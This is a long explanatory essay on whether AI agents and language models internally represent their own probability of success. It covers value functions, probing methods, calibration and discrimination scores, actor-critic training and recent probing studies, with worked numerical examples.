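# Do trained agents represent their own prospects of success, and does it matter?

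## What would it mean for an agent to represent its own chances of success?

A success estimate is a quantity that tracks the probability that an agent will succeed at its task. The agent may hold this estimate internally or state it. Psychologists study the human and animal counterpart as part of metacognition, the monitoring or control of one's own cognitive processes. Language models now work as agents, taking dozens of steps on their own to repair software, and researchers have begun to look for success estimates in them too, both in the numbers they give when asked and in their neural network activity.

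*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A software engineer wants a coding agent to fix an error in a login service. Before any code is written, she asks an agent to estimate the chance of success, and it answers 72%. Partway through the repair, another agent reads the work so far, finds the diagnosis correct and estimates 78%. An agent reviewing the finished patch estimates 92%, and one told to look for bugs still estimates 85%, but the patch fails.

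At the time of the 78% figure, the coding agent had read some files, settled on a diagnosis and started to edit. All four figures came from other agents, built on the same language model but observing from outside, so they don't show what the coding agent itself could "know" at that point. Perhaps nothing in its network distinguished this repair from one that was going to work. Or perhaps something did, and it even affected the next step, say by prompting one more test, without appearing in anything the agent wrote. Before asking which is true, it helps to settle what the right figure would have been.

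### The quantity an estimate would track

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, has a name for that figure. An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action. For a language model the rule is a neural network, and the action is the next word or the next command to edit a file. An attempt is one complete run at a task, from the first step to the outcome. A reward is a number that scores how things went. The value of a situation is the reward the agent can expect from there if it continues with its present policy. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), adds up rewards along the way, but a coding task usually pays only at the end, so the definition shrinks to

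V(s) = E[R | s, π]

where s is the situation, π the policy, R the final reward, and E an average over all the ways the attempt might go on from s. If R is 1 when the patch passes its tests and 0 when it fails, then

V(s) = 1 × P(pass | s, π) + 0 × P(fail | s, π) = P(pass | s, π).

For a pass-or-fail task, value simply is the agent's probability of success.

Value depends on the policy as well as the situation, so a stronger agent starting from the same half-edited code would have a different value there. A single outcome also reveals little about value, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two tasks from Django, a widely used web framework. One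 agent attempted each task ten times. It solved one of them nine times and the other once, so its values at the start were roughly 0.9 and 0.1. The single failure on the easier task does not make 0.9 wrong. Similarly, the failed login repair does not by itself show that the 78% was wrong, since an agent whose value is 0.78 fails 22 times in a hundred.

An estimate can also differ from the value because the agent lacks relevant facts, such as the contents of a test it never sees. Kaddour and colleagues therefore define P(IS), the "probability that I succeed", as conditional on the information available when someone asks for the estimate. The "I" refers loosely to any agent running on the same model, including a fresh one that had no part in the work.

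### Four claims in one phrase

The statement that an agent represents its chances of success can mean any of these:

- An outsider can read the estimate from the agent's internal activity.
- The agent's behaviour depends on the estimate.
- The agent can report the estimate.
- The estimate concerns this agent, and not just how hard the task would be for anyone.

Writers often slide from one to another, and evidence for one of them can be nearly worthless for the next.

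Researchers usually look for such an estimate with a probe, a small predictor trained to recover some quantity from a network's internal activity. At each word, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, which has 2,560 entries in the model that Di Cicco (2026) studied in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*. A linear probe gives each entry a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. Researchers fit the weights on attempts whose outcomes they know, then test the probe on new tasks. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, did this for agents in the middle of repairs, across 22,714 attempts at 1,231 tasks. The probes predicted well above chance whether the current code would pass its tests. They also predicted, less accurately, how the code would fare after edits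 that the agent would make up to about 25 steps later. This second result is closer to a success estimate, and it suggests that someone using a probe might have learned something about the agent's prospects halfway through the login repair. Silva and colleagues state that they have not shown that the agent uses any of this information when it acts.

A network can contain information that doesn't affect its output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision network to count shapes in simple images. In its last layers, a probe on the activity at the shapes' locations recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy. But replacing that activity with activity from an image containing a different number of shapes didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe recovered the count poorly, yet the same kind of replacement changed the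 answer from one to two. Although this network doesn't estimate its chances of success, the same reasoning applies to agents that might. A probe's accuracy doesn't establish whether an agent's behaviour depends on what the probe reads. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result in language models, where removing the features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

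An agent's behaviour can depend on an estimate that the agent cannot report. A simple maze-learning program stores an estimate of the reward from each turn at every junction, and takes the turn with the highest estimate. Its route depends entirely on these estimates, so editing them changes the route, but the program can only output moves. An animal in an opt-out test, where it can decline a trial and take a smaller but certain reward instead, also cannot put its confidence into words.

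Language models can put their confidence into words, which makes their case less clear. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models multiple-choice questions with the option of declining to answer. In one of the models, they also used steering, which means changing a network's internal activity along a chosen direction to see how its behaviour changes, and found that internal confidence affects how often the model declines. Separately, they asked each model to place its confidence in one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These stated classes separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities the model had assigned to its own answers, so the stated confidence leaves out some of the information inside the model.

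An agent's stated chance of success also counts as a report only if it depends on the agent's internal state. An agent that writes "90%" before every task isn't reporting anything, because it would write the same figure whatever its internal state. Even a figure that varies may reflect something other than the agent's chance of success. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes activity in the model Gemma 4 31B that correlates with stated confidence and strongly predicts whether the model will commit to an answer. That activity is nearly independent of the activity that correlates with being correct.

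Suppose an agent reads the two Django tasks and accurately estimates its chance of success as 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other. Suppose too that it reports these estimates, that a probe can find them in its network, and that it skips tasks when the estimate is low. The estimates may still contain no information specific to this agent. Someone who had watched a different agent attempt the same two tasks might have given the same figures. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared two language models that had each attempted the same 500 tasks ten times, the models' success rates per task had a correlation of 0.863. Because models mostly struggle with the same tasks, an agent can do well on most tests of self-knowledge just by judging how hard tasks are for agents in general.

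Two kinds of evidence could distinguish an agent's estimate of its own success from an estimate of task difficulty. First, the estimate might be higher on tasks that this agent solves and others do not. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) takes a step towards this by training one set of probes on how hard humans find a question and another on whether the model will succeed. Second, the estimate might differ between two attempts by the same agent at the same task, where difficulty is constant. Some doubt would remain even then, because an outsider reading the two attempts might also see the difference.

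*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets out Harding's three criteria for when a probe has found a representation of a linguistic property, such as whether a noun is plural. The activity must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in the right way for its task, and it must be possible for the activity to misrepresent the property. Applied to success estimates, these criteria require a readable estimate, behaviour that depends on it, and the possibility of error, such as a high estimate in an attempt whose value is low. They don't require a report, so the maze program qualifies. Whether the estimate is about this agent is a separate question about what the activity represents, and a probe alone is weak evidence on it. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues, a successful probe shows that the activity carries correlational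 information about the target, even if the probe has picked up something else that correlates with it. Task difficulty correlates very closely with success, so a probe for success may be picking up difficulty instead.

### Scoring an estimate

Testing any of these claims requires comparing the estimate with the actual outcome. The common scores for this comparison measure different things, and a small example shows how much they can differ.

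In-advance confidence is the chance of success an agent states before starting a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) contrasts it with after-the-fact confidence, which a model states once it has an answer. A model that reasons at length in private before replying can solve a short coding task first and then "predict" its success, so Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning budget to zero for their single-step tasks.

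The agent had forecast 0.9 and 0.7 for the two tasks it succeeds on, and 0.8 and 0.6 for the two it fails.

An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, a calibrated agent succeeds on 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 0.7 chance of success. Four forecasts are far too few to check this at each probability level, but they allow a coarser measure, overconfidence, which is the average forecast minus the success rate. The average forecast here is 0.75 and the agent succeeded half the time, so its overconfidence is 0.25.

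Discrimination is how well the forecasts rank successes above failures, regardless of their absolute level. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose two successes had forecasts of 0.9 and 0.7, and two failures had forecasts of 0.8 and 0.6. The success had the higher forecast in every pair except 0.7 against 0.8, so three of the four pairs are in the right order and AUROC is 0.75.

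The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. The squared differences are 0.01 and 0.09 for the successes and 0.64 and 0.36 for the failures, so the Brier score is their average, 0.275.

Compare an agent that says 0.5 every time, and one that takes the original forecasts and lowers each by 0.25.

| Forecasts (successes; failures) | Overconfidence | AUROC | Brier score |
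|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7; 0.8, 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.275 |
| 0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.65, 0.45; 0.55, 0.35 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.2125 |

The constant forecast gets a better Brier score than the original agent and is perfectly calibrated on these four tasks, but it doesn't help in deciding which task to attempt. Anyone with a record of past outcomes can remove the agent's overconfidence from outside by lowering all its forecasts together. This can't fix a bad ranking, because it doesn't change the order of the forecasts. Discrimination is therefore better evidence than calibration of whether an agent contains a success estimate, and an overconfident agent may well contain a good one.

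Probes on real data can score much like the constant forecaster. Silva and colleagues probed for several properties of code, including whether it could be parsed. On one of their two benchmarks, more than 92% of cases passed. If the pass rate were exactly 92%, a predictor that always answered 0.92 would get a Brier score of about 0.074. Their probes for this property also had low Brier scores, but their AUROC was below 0.60.

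AUROC can also mislead, because it can be high even when forecasts don't distinguish successes from failures within a task. Suppose every attempt at the easier of the two Django tasks gets a forecast of 0.9 and every attempt at the harder one gets 0.1. The twenty attempts include ten successes and ten failures, which form 100 success-failure pairs. The forecasts correctly rank the 81 pairs that match a success on the easier task with a failure on the harder one. They wrongly rank one pair, the single success on the harder task and the single failure on the easier one. The other 18 pairs each come from within one task, so they are ties and count as half. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100, or 0.900, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report. Within either task, it is exactly 0.500.

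On a large benchmark, the ties are a tiny share of all pairs. In two of the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, more than 99.93% of the pairs consisted of attempts at different tasks. An estimate can therefore have a high AUROC across many tasks even if it never changes during an attempt. In the agent halfway through the login repair, such an estimate would carry no information about how the repair was going.

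## Why would training produce such an estimate?

Many reinforcement learning agents have an estimate of their prospects of success that changes at every step, because their designers built one in. It is harder to say whether an agent would develop one without this help. The question matters for language models, because developers now often train them without a built-in estimate.

### Agents with a built-in estimate

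The simplest way to train a policy is to let it act, wait for the reward, and make every action in the successful attempts more probable. This is wasteful, because success may have little to do with what the agent did. For example, an agent can take several clumsy steps and still get a reward of 1 because the bug was easy to fix.

Actor-critic learning corrects for this by training a policy, called the actor, together with a critic that estimates the value of the current situation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, describes the critic as a "learned measuring instrument" and not a second agent. In some designs the critic has its own network, while in others it shares most of its layers with the actor and has a separate output.

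After each action, the algorithm compares the critic's new estimate with its previous one. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation before the action, s′ is the situation after it, and r is any reward received in between. The discount γ is a number up to 1. Later rewards count for less when γ is below 1, but in what follows it is 1.

Suppose the critic gives the login repair a 0.60 chance of success at the start. The agent opens the right file and the estimate rises to 0.75. No reward has arrived, so the error is 0 + 0.75 − 0.60 = +0.15. The agent writes a patch, the estimate rises to 0.90, and the error is +0.15 again. Then the agent submits the patch and the tests fail. The reward is 0 and no later reward is possible, so the last error is 0 + 0 − 0.90 = −0.90.

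The algorithm uses each error to update both the critic and the actor. It moves the critic's earlier estimate towards the later one, so after many failures like this the critic would rate such patches well below 0.90. It also makes the actor's action more probable if the error was positive and less probable if it was negative. The three errors add up to −0.60, which is the outcome minus the starting estimate, so the critic has divided a single result for the whole attempt into credit and blame for individual steps.

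Only the actor chooses actions, so engineers can delete the critic once training ends. In *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, Song, Yang and Wang (2017) trained small networks on tasks from neuroscience. They found that learning was much less reliable without a critic, but that the trained network didn't need one to perform the task. Deleting a separate critic may leave the agent with no estimate, but if the actor and critic shared layers, those layers may still carry information the critic used.

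A critic can also use information that the agent never has. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) trained a language model to solve sudoku puzzles one cell at a time and showed the completed grid only to the critic. This improved training more than similar help did on their other tasks. They suggest that an ordinary critic would have had to solve much of the puzzle to judge a half-filled grid. So even when a critic's estimates are very good, its agent may not have been able to make the same ones.

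Venkatraman and colleagues also describe how language-model training moved away from critics. Earlier systems typically used a second copy of the language model as the critic, which output a single number. Newer methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization) run several attempts at the same task and compare each reward with the group's average. If three of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.375, so every word in a passing attempt gets a credit of 0.625 and every word in a failing one gets −0.375. The average is an estimate of the model's value at the start of the task, but the training software computes it from the rewards, and training doesn't require the network to predict it.

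### Does acting well require knowing the odds?

One argument says that a good policy contains value information anyway. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, offer it as motivation for their search for "value neurons", and state that it isn't a proof. It starts from an idealised agent that earns a small bonus for keeping its choices random. Write Q(s,a) for the value of taking action a in situation s and continuing from there. The best policy for such an agent is

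π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the sum of exp(Q(s,a)/τ) over all available actions, and the temperature τ sets how random the choices are. If V(s) stands for τ log Z(s), taking logarithms gives

log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ.

The policy's probabilities and the values partly determine each other in this equation. From this, Xu and colleagues infer that a sufficiently capable policy may implicitly encode information about value.

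However, the equation contains only a difference, so adding 0.3 to the value of every action in a situation also raises V(s) by 0.3 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose an agent has two possible actions, worth 0.9 and 0.8, and τ is 0.1. It chooses the first with probability e⁹/(e⁹ + e⁸), or 0.73. If the actions were instead worth 0.2 and 0.1, the probability would be e²/(e² + e¹), which is also 0.73. The agent would succeed about 87% of the time in the first situation and 17% in the second, but it behaves identically in both. We can therefore infer from its choices that one action is better by 0.1, but not how likely the agent is to succeed.

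The level can be worked out only after an attempt is complete. When a language model adds a word, the next state is certain, so τ log π(a|s) equals the temporal-difference error for that step. These errors add up to the final reward minus the starting value, so someone who knew τ and the final reward could calculate the starting value. An agent halfway through a repair doesn't yet know the final reward.

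*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) describes two levels of the video game Ninja that open with the same layout in different colours. The right first move is the same in both. But a standard agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other, so the shorter level has a higher value because of discounting. To predict value, a network has to recognise the level, perhaps from its background colour, which is useless for choosing the move.

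*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) makes the same point with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor only needs to distinguish parts to accept from parts to reject, while the critic needs to know how many parts are left.

In experiments by Garcin and colleagues, however, actors with their own network carried 37% more information about value than networks shared by actor and critic, across a benchmark of 16 games, although nothing trained these actors to predict value. The researchers traced the difference to the critic's influence on training, which had steered the agents into situations where value was easier to read from the screen. The actors extracted about the same fraction of the available value information as the shared networks did.

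Value information can appear even without training. *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues, 2021) reports that when a robot-control network with random weights received compressed camera images, its activity was already arranged by reward. The arrangement disappeared with raw images, so it must have come from the compressed inputs. A probe that finds value in a trained policy may likewise be detecting information that was already in the inputs.

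Trained policies could therefore choose well without a success estimate, but they may still have one. A network might estimate each action's prospects separately and then compare them, in which case it would also contain the level.

### When the level matters

The level affects choices once the agent has an outside option, meaning an action whose payoff doesn't depend on how the task is going. Suppose the agent in the example has a third action, stopping to ask an engineer for help, which is always worth 0.5. The same formula gives stopping a probability of about 1% when the two repair actions are worth 0.9 and 0.8, and about 94% when they are worth 0.2 and 0.1. Raising the values of both repair actions together now changes the policy because the payoff for stopping stays the same.

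A fixed payoff requires only a coarse estimate, since the agent just has to distinguish a chance of success above 0.5 from one below it. Payoffs that vary from task to task would require a finer estimate.

An agent that can restart has a particular reason to track its current attempt's chance of success. Suppose a fresh attempt at the login repair has a 0.6 chance of success, and after a wrong turn the current attempt's chance has fallen to 0.3. If restarting takes little time or effort, the agent should restart. To make that choice, it needs an estimate that changes as the current attempt goes well or badly. Knowing only how hard the task is wouldn't help, because the task is the same either way.

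Training creates pressure to learn when to stop only if it rewards stopping more than failing. If a coding agent gets a reward of 1 for a passing patch and 0 for everything else, it gets the same reward for stopping as for failing, so it loses nothing by continuing with a hopeless repair.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related theorem in *General agents contain world models*. Their example is a robot that can either repair a machine or find an engineer. If the robot is competent at such either-or goals, its choice indicates which one is more likely to succeed. An outsider who poses many such choices can estimate the probabilities that govern the robot's surroundings. The error is at most 0.1 for an event with an even chance and an agent that handles sequences of 51 sub-goals as well as any agent could. They also prove that no useful bound on the error exists for agents that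 pursue only immediate outcomes. The theorem concerns the environment's probabilities when the agent can observe everything, and it doesn't show whether a probe could find them in the network.

Song and colleagues trained networks to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. On a random half of the trials, a network could take a small, certain reward instead of answering. The networks were not told when to take it. According to Song and colleagues, they learned from rewards alone to act on an internal estimate of the probability that their answer was correct.

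Evolution also selects behaviour by its payoff. In *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, Watson (2024) simulated evolution under the rule psychologists use in opt-out tests on animals. Each simulated individual made 100 decisions. In each, it could take a guaranteed payoff of 1 or attempt a task that yielded R for success and nothing for failure. The chance of success varied from one decision to the next.

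Each individual inherited a bias towards or away from attempting tasks and a level of metacognition from 0 to 1. Higher metacognition made the individual's estimate of its chances less noisy, but reduced its lifetime payoff by an amount that Watson varied from 5 to 20 points. An individual attempted the task if the sum of its estimate and bias, multiplied by R, was more than 1. Individuals with higher total payoffs had more offspring, and small mutations changed the traits.

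Metacognition evolved under two conditions:

- The chance of success varied widely between decisions, especially when it averaged 0.5 and R was 2.
- The task was hard but well paid, with an average chance of 0.25 and R above 2. When R was 4, metacognition evolved at almost every setting, even at the highest cost.

In the clearest cases (0.5 × 2 and 0.25 × 4), an average attempt is worth exactly 1, the same as declining. Always attempting and always declining then score the same on average, so an agent can do better only by telling good chances from bad ones. The benefit also depends on how much the chances vary. With an average chance of 0.5 and R at 2, perfect choices would earn about 32 points more than a fixed habit at the widest variation Watson tried, but only about 9 more at the narrowest, a gain that most of the costs in the simulation would cancel.

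Bias evolved without metacognition when the chances of success hardly varied. Selection on metacognition was also weak when tasks were easy and the rewards were high, because individuals with a strong bias and no metacognition did just as well.

The simulation shows when the benefits of an estimate outweigh its drawbacks, but it assumes that the ability to make one can evolve. Watson also notes that the results would probably be the same if individuals estimated the size of the reward instead of their chance of success. Every individual facing a given task had the same chance of success, so the trait amounts to judging difficulty accurately, and the model doesn't select for knowledge of one's own particular abilities.

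### Estimates found in trained networks

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network to play it and then probed for value. Probes that read activity from the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in value, depending on the layer, while probes that read one square at a time explained 41.0% to 79.2%.

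Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the whole-board probe was indirectly counting the squares the agent would still step on, which would make these figures weaker evidence of a success estimate than they appear. The agent lost 0.1 points per step and gained 1 for each box it put on a target and 10 for finishing. Ignoring discounting, a level that the agent is certain to solve, with four boxes left to place, has a value of 11 if it needs 30 more steps and 8 if it needs 60, although the chance of success is the same. Other probes had already shown that the network represents its planned route, in some cases 50 steps ahead, so the whole-board probe could have used that route to count the remaining steps. Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for signs that the network assigned values to competing plans and chose between them, but found none.

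The Sokoban result provides little evidence about policies trained without a critic, because this network's actor and critic shared layers and the probe was trained to predict the critic's output rather than the outcome of the game.

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn et al., 2026) describes a training method called POISE, which replaces the critic with a linear probe on the language model being trained. The probe predicts the expected reward on a task from the model's activity at the end of the task description and at the end of its reasoning, along with how uncertain the model was about each word it wrote. The training algorithm subtracts this prediction from the actual reward, as it would with a critic's estimate.

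If the probe could tell from the last lines of a finished attempt that it had succeeded, it would predict a reward of 1. The difference from the actual reward would be 0, and the model would learn nothing from its success. POISE therefore runs two attempts at each task and uses the activity in each one to set the estimate for the other. On seven mathematics benchmarks, this raised the average score of the model Qwen3-4B from 25.8 to 50.1. When Choi and colleagues let each attempt set its own estimate, the score reached only 40.7. With a separate, full-sized critic, it reached 49.3.

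POISE also did slightly better than a leading group-average method when training covered six subjects, averaging 58.1 to the other method's 56.8 on Qwen3-4B and 49.9 to 48.0 on a version of OLMo 3. Response length predicted value much less well than the model's activity did, so the probe was using more than the tendency of hard tasks to produce long answers.

Choi and colleagues started from a version of OLMo that its developers had saved just before they began training it on automatically checked tasks. POISE fitted its first probes after 16 training steps. The new rewards had little time to create the information those probes read, so it must have come mostly from earlier training.

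This is good evidence that language models carry value information even without a critic. But the probe learns to predict the reward of a different attempt at the same task, so it estimates how hard the task is for this model rather than how the current attempt is going. The probe also supplies its estimate to the training algorithm, so the result doesn't show whether the model uses the same information when it acts.

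### What human text might add

Language models learn to predict human text before they are trained with rewards, and this first stage could already produce estimates of success. Prediction training penalises misplaced confidence, so the size of each probability matters. If a question has a one-word answer, the probability the model gives that word is close to an estimate of being right. But in a longer task, such as a forty-step repair, there is no single word whose probability estimates the chance of success.

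Longer texts might produce a broader estimate. In a worked solution, whether the next line is "which proves the claim" or "that can't be right" depends on how the work has gone so far. Programmers on help forums also sometimes give up, start again or ask someone. Tracking their prospects would help a model predict when they will do so, even if the model was never rewarded for stopping.

An estimate learned this way would be about the people who wrote the text. Models fail at some tasks people find easy and succeed at others people find hard, and ordinary human writing contains no record of a new model's attempts. A model could start with a good estimate of what people find hard and still need training on its own successes and failures to learn where it differs from them.

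## Can success be predicted from a language model's internal activity?

If training leaves a language model with an estimate of its own success, part of that estimate may exist before the model writes anything. To look for this early estimate, researchers record the model's internal activity at the last word of each question and train a probe to predict from that activity whether the model will answer correctly. The probe is not given the answer, so it can use only what the model computed while reading the question.

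### Questions with short answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, they put the question into the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know", which pushed the estimate towards two thirds. The target was therefore the model's value at the start of the task.

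When trained only on trivia, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.624 on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Its calibration transferred less well than its ranking. Its Brier score on arithmetic improved from 0.194 to 0.042 when the training data included arithmetic and other tasks.

P(IK) also changed with the material in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about Idaho's hall of fame came before the question. On mathematics problems, partial solutions raised P(IK), misleading ones raised it less, and hints meant for a different problem lowered it.

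An estimate of how hard the question is for anyone would change in the same way, since an article containing the answer helps any reader. To separate general difficulty from what a particular model knows, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) in two 12-billion-parameter models pretrained on different text, then compared its values on trivia questions that only one model got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the 650 questions that only A got right and 0.408 on the 826 that only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. So P(IK) contains some information about the particular model, but differences of 0.055 and 0.068 are small given that one model got each question right and the other got it wrong.

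P(IK) training adjusted the whole network, so it may have created some of the information it used. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, avoided this by leaving their models unchanged. They studied six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each one, they averaged the activity over the trivia questions it answered correctly (μ₁) and over those it got wrong (μ₀), and used the difference as a direction:

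w = μ₁ − μ₀

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

Here h is the activity for a new question, μ is the midpoint between the two averages, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. A higher score means the activity lies further towards the side of the correct answers. A direction found from 2,560 questions worked as well as one found from the full set of 48,540.

For comparison, they trained an outside predictor on the same trivia results. Its only input was the text of each question, converted into numbers by a separate OpenAI model. They also asked each model to state its confidence. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models, always with the probe and the outside predictor trained on trivia.

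| Test questions | Probe | Outside predictor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 | 0.502–0.643 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 | 0.499–0.637 |
| Countries of cities | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 | 0.500–0.758 |
| Simple sums | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 | 0.499–0.913 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 | 0.500–0.665 |
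| GSM8K | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 | 0.503–0.598 |

On trivia, the outside predictor did better than the probe for five of the six models. The activity may still have held at least as much information, because the probe was built by subtracting two averages, a cruder method than the one the outside predictor used. On birth years, cities and sums, the probe did better for every model. The outside predictor may have learned which trivia topics each model was weak on, which would help little with a new kind of question.

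The probe may be detecting how familiar the model is with a question's subject. Questions about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly. Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, which scored even lower than the questions they answered incorrectly. Familiarity predicts success well in trivia, where a model mostly either has the fact or doesn't. It helps little with a GSM8K math problem about someone selling hair clips to friends in April and May, because every word in the problem is familiar.

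Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest instead that factual and arithmetic correctness have separate directions in the network. But their trivia direction worked well on sums such as 5 plus 2, so arithmetic alone can't explain why it does poorly on GSM8K problems, which, unlike the sums, need several steps.

*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) found a limit outside arithmetic. Probes trained to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B would get a multiple-choice question wrong did little better than chance. The study probed the model at the end of the prompt, before it wrote an explanation and chose an answer. Other probes often correctly predicted which answer the model would choose, whether it would decline to answer and whether its output would break a required format. Using these probes' predictions when their confidence was high reduced computation by 65% on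 average across 27 datasets, with at most a 1.4% loss of accuracy.

Their explanation is that spotting a wrong answer takes knowledge the model lacks. That can't be the whole reason, because a model's activity can show that a name is unfamiliar even when the model lacks the relevant fact. Lucky guesses don't explain the probes' failure either. Suppose a model reliably answers half the questions correctly and guesses from four options on the rest. A probe that perfectly separated the two groups would still have an AUROC of 0.9. Ashok and May also found that the model was more likely to be wrong when a probe misjudged which answer it would choose. Its activity therefore seems to contain something related to errors that their error probes missed. One possible reason they missed it is that all the options in a multiple-choice question can be familiar, which would make familiarity a poor guide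 to errors.

### When the model reasons before it answers

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi and colleagues trained two sets of probes on problems from American school mathematics competitions, one to predict how difficult a problem is for humans and one to predict the model's own success. The problems have difficulty ratings based on the results of large numbers of students. Both sets use the model's activity from before it writes its first word.

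The probe's predictions were scored by rank correlation, which is 1 if they put the problems in exactly the right order and 0 if their order is unrelated to the right one. The correlation was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty, depending on the model, but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. A predictor that used only the problem's word frequencies reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty and 0.25 to 0.47 for success.

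Part of the gap may come from the labels. Each success rate for GPT-OSS-20B came from five attempts. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time has a 59% chance of being solved on all five, so it often gets the same label as a problem the model always solves, and no probe can rank such problems correctly. The Qwen models made 50 attempts per problem, and their correlations were the highest, at 0.64. The probes for the model's own success still predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the human ratings did, so they contained information that the ratings lacked.

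GPT-OSS-20B has three reasoning settings, which control how much reasoning it writes before answering. The next table shows averages over three collections of mathematics problems. The model attempts each problem five times, and its most common answer is the one scored for accuracy. Every column after accuracy is an AUROC.

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Word frequencies | Question length |
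|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

As the model reasoned more, it succeeded more often, but the linear probe predicted its success less well. The predictors that saw only the text also got worse, and the probe's lead over the word-frequency predictor shrank only from 0.10 to 0.06. Success had become harder to predict from the question by any of these simple methods, so most of the probe's decline probably has little to do with how the network stores information.

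Some of this is arithmetic. Suppose a model has a 0.98 chance of success on half the problems and 0.75 on the rest, for an accuracy of 86.5%. A predictor that knew these chances exactly would have an AUROC of 0.75. If more reasoning raises the lower chance to 0.86, accuracy rises to 92%, but a predictor that knew the new chances exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.70, because the problems are now more alike in difficulty and which ones the model fails depends more on chance.

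When a model reasons, the events that decide whether it succeeds also happen after the probe has taken its reading. The model may make a mistake on the tenth line and correct it on the twentieth, or fail to. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, measured how long the outcome stays undecided by cutting off the reasoning of two small models partway and having them finish it several times. At 148 of the cutoff points, the first four continuations gave mixed results, so Bulut ran four more. At 55 of those, the model succeeded in three, four or five of the eight continuations. The best possible estimate of success there would be close to 0.5, even though the model had already done some of the reasoning.

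A model's success also depends on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it can use for reasoning. On one group of problems, Bulut found that Ministral-3 3B solved none within 1,024 tokens and 79% within 8,192. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports a similar effect on GSM8K. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of a small model's answers were marked correct. When the limit was 448, 94.2% of the answers that the marking program could read were correct. A probe trained on results from the shorter limit would partly predict whether the model would run out of tokens.

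The nonlinear probe's score of 0.76 at the high setting suggests that the model's activity still contained some information about success that a weighted sum can't extract. But the evidence is mixed, because on the competition problems, where the target was the success rate, the nonlinear probe's rank correlation at the high setting was just 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe.

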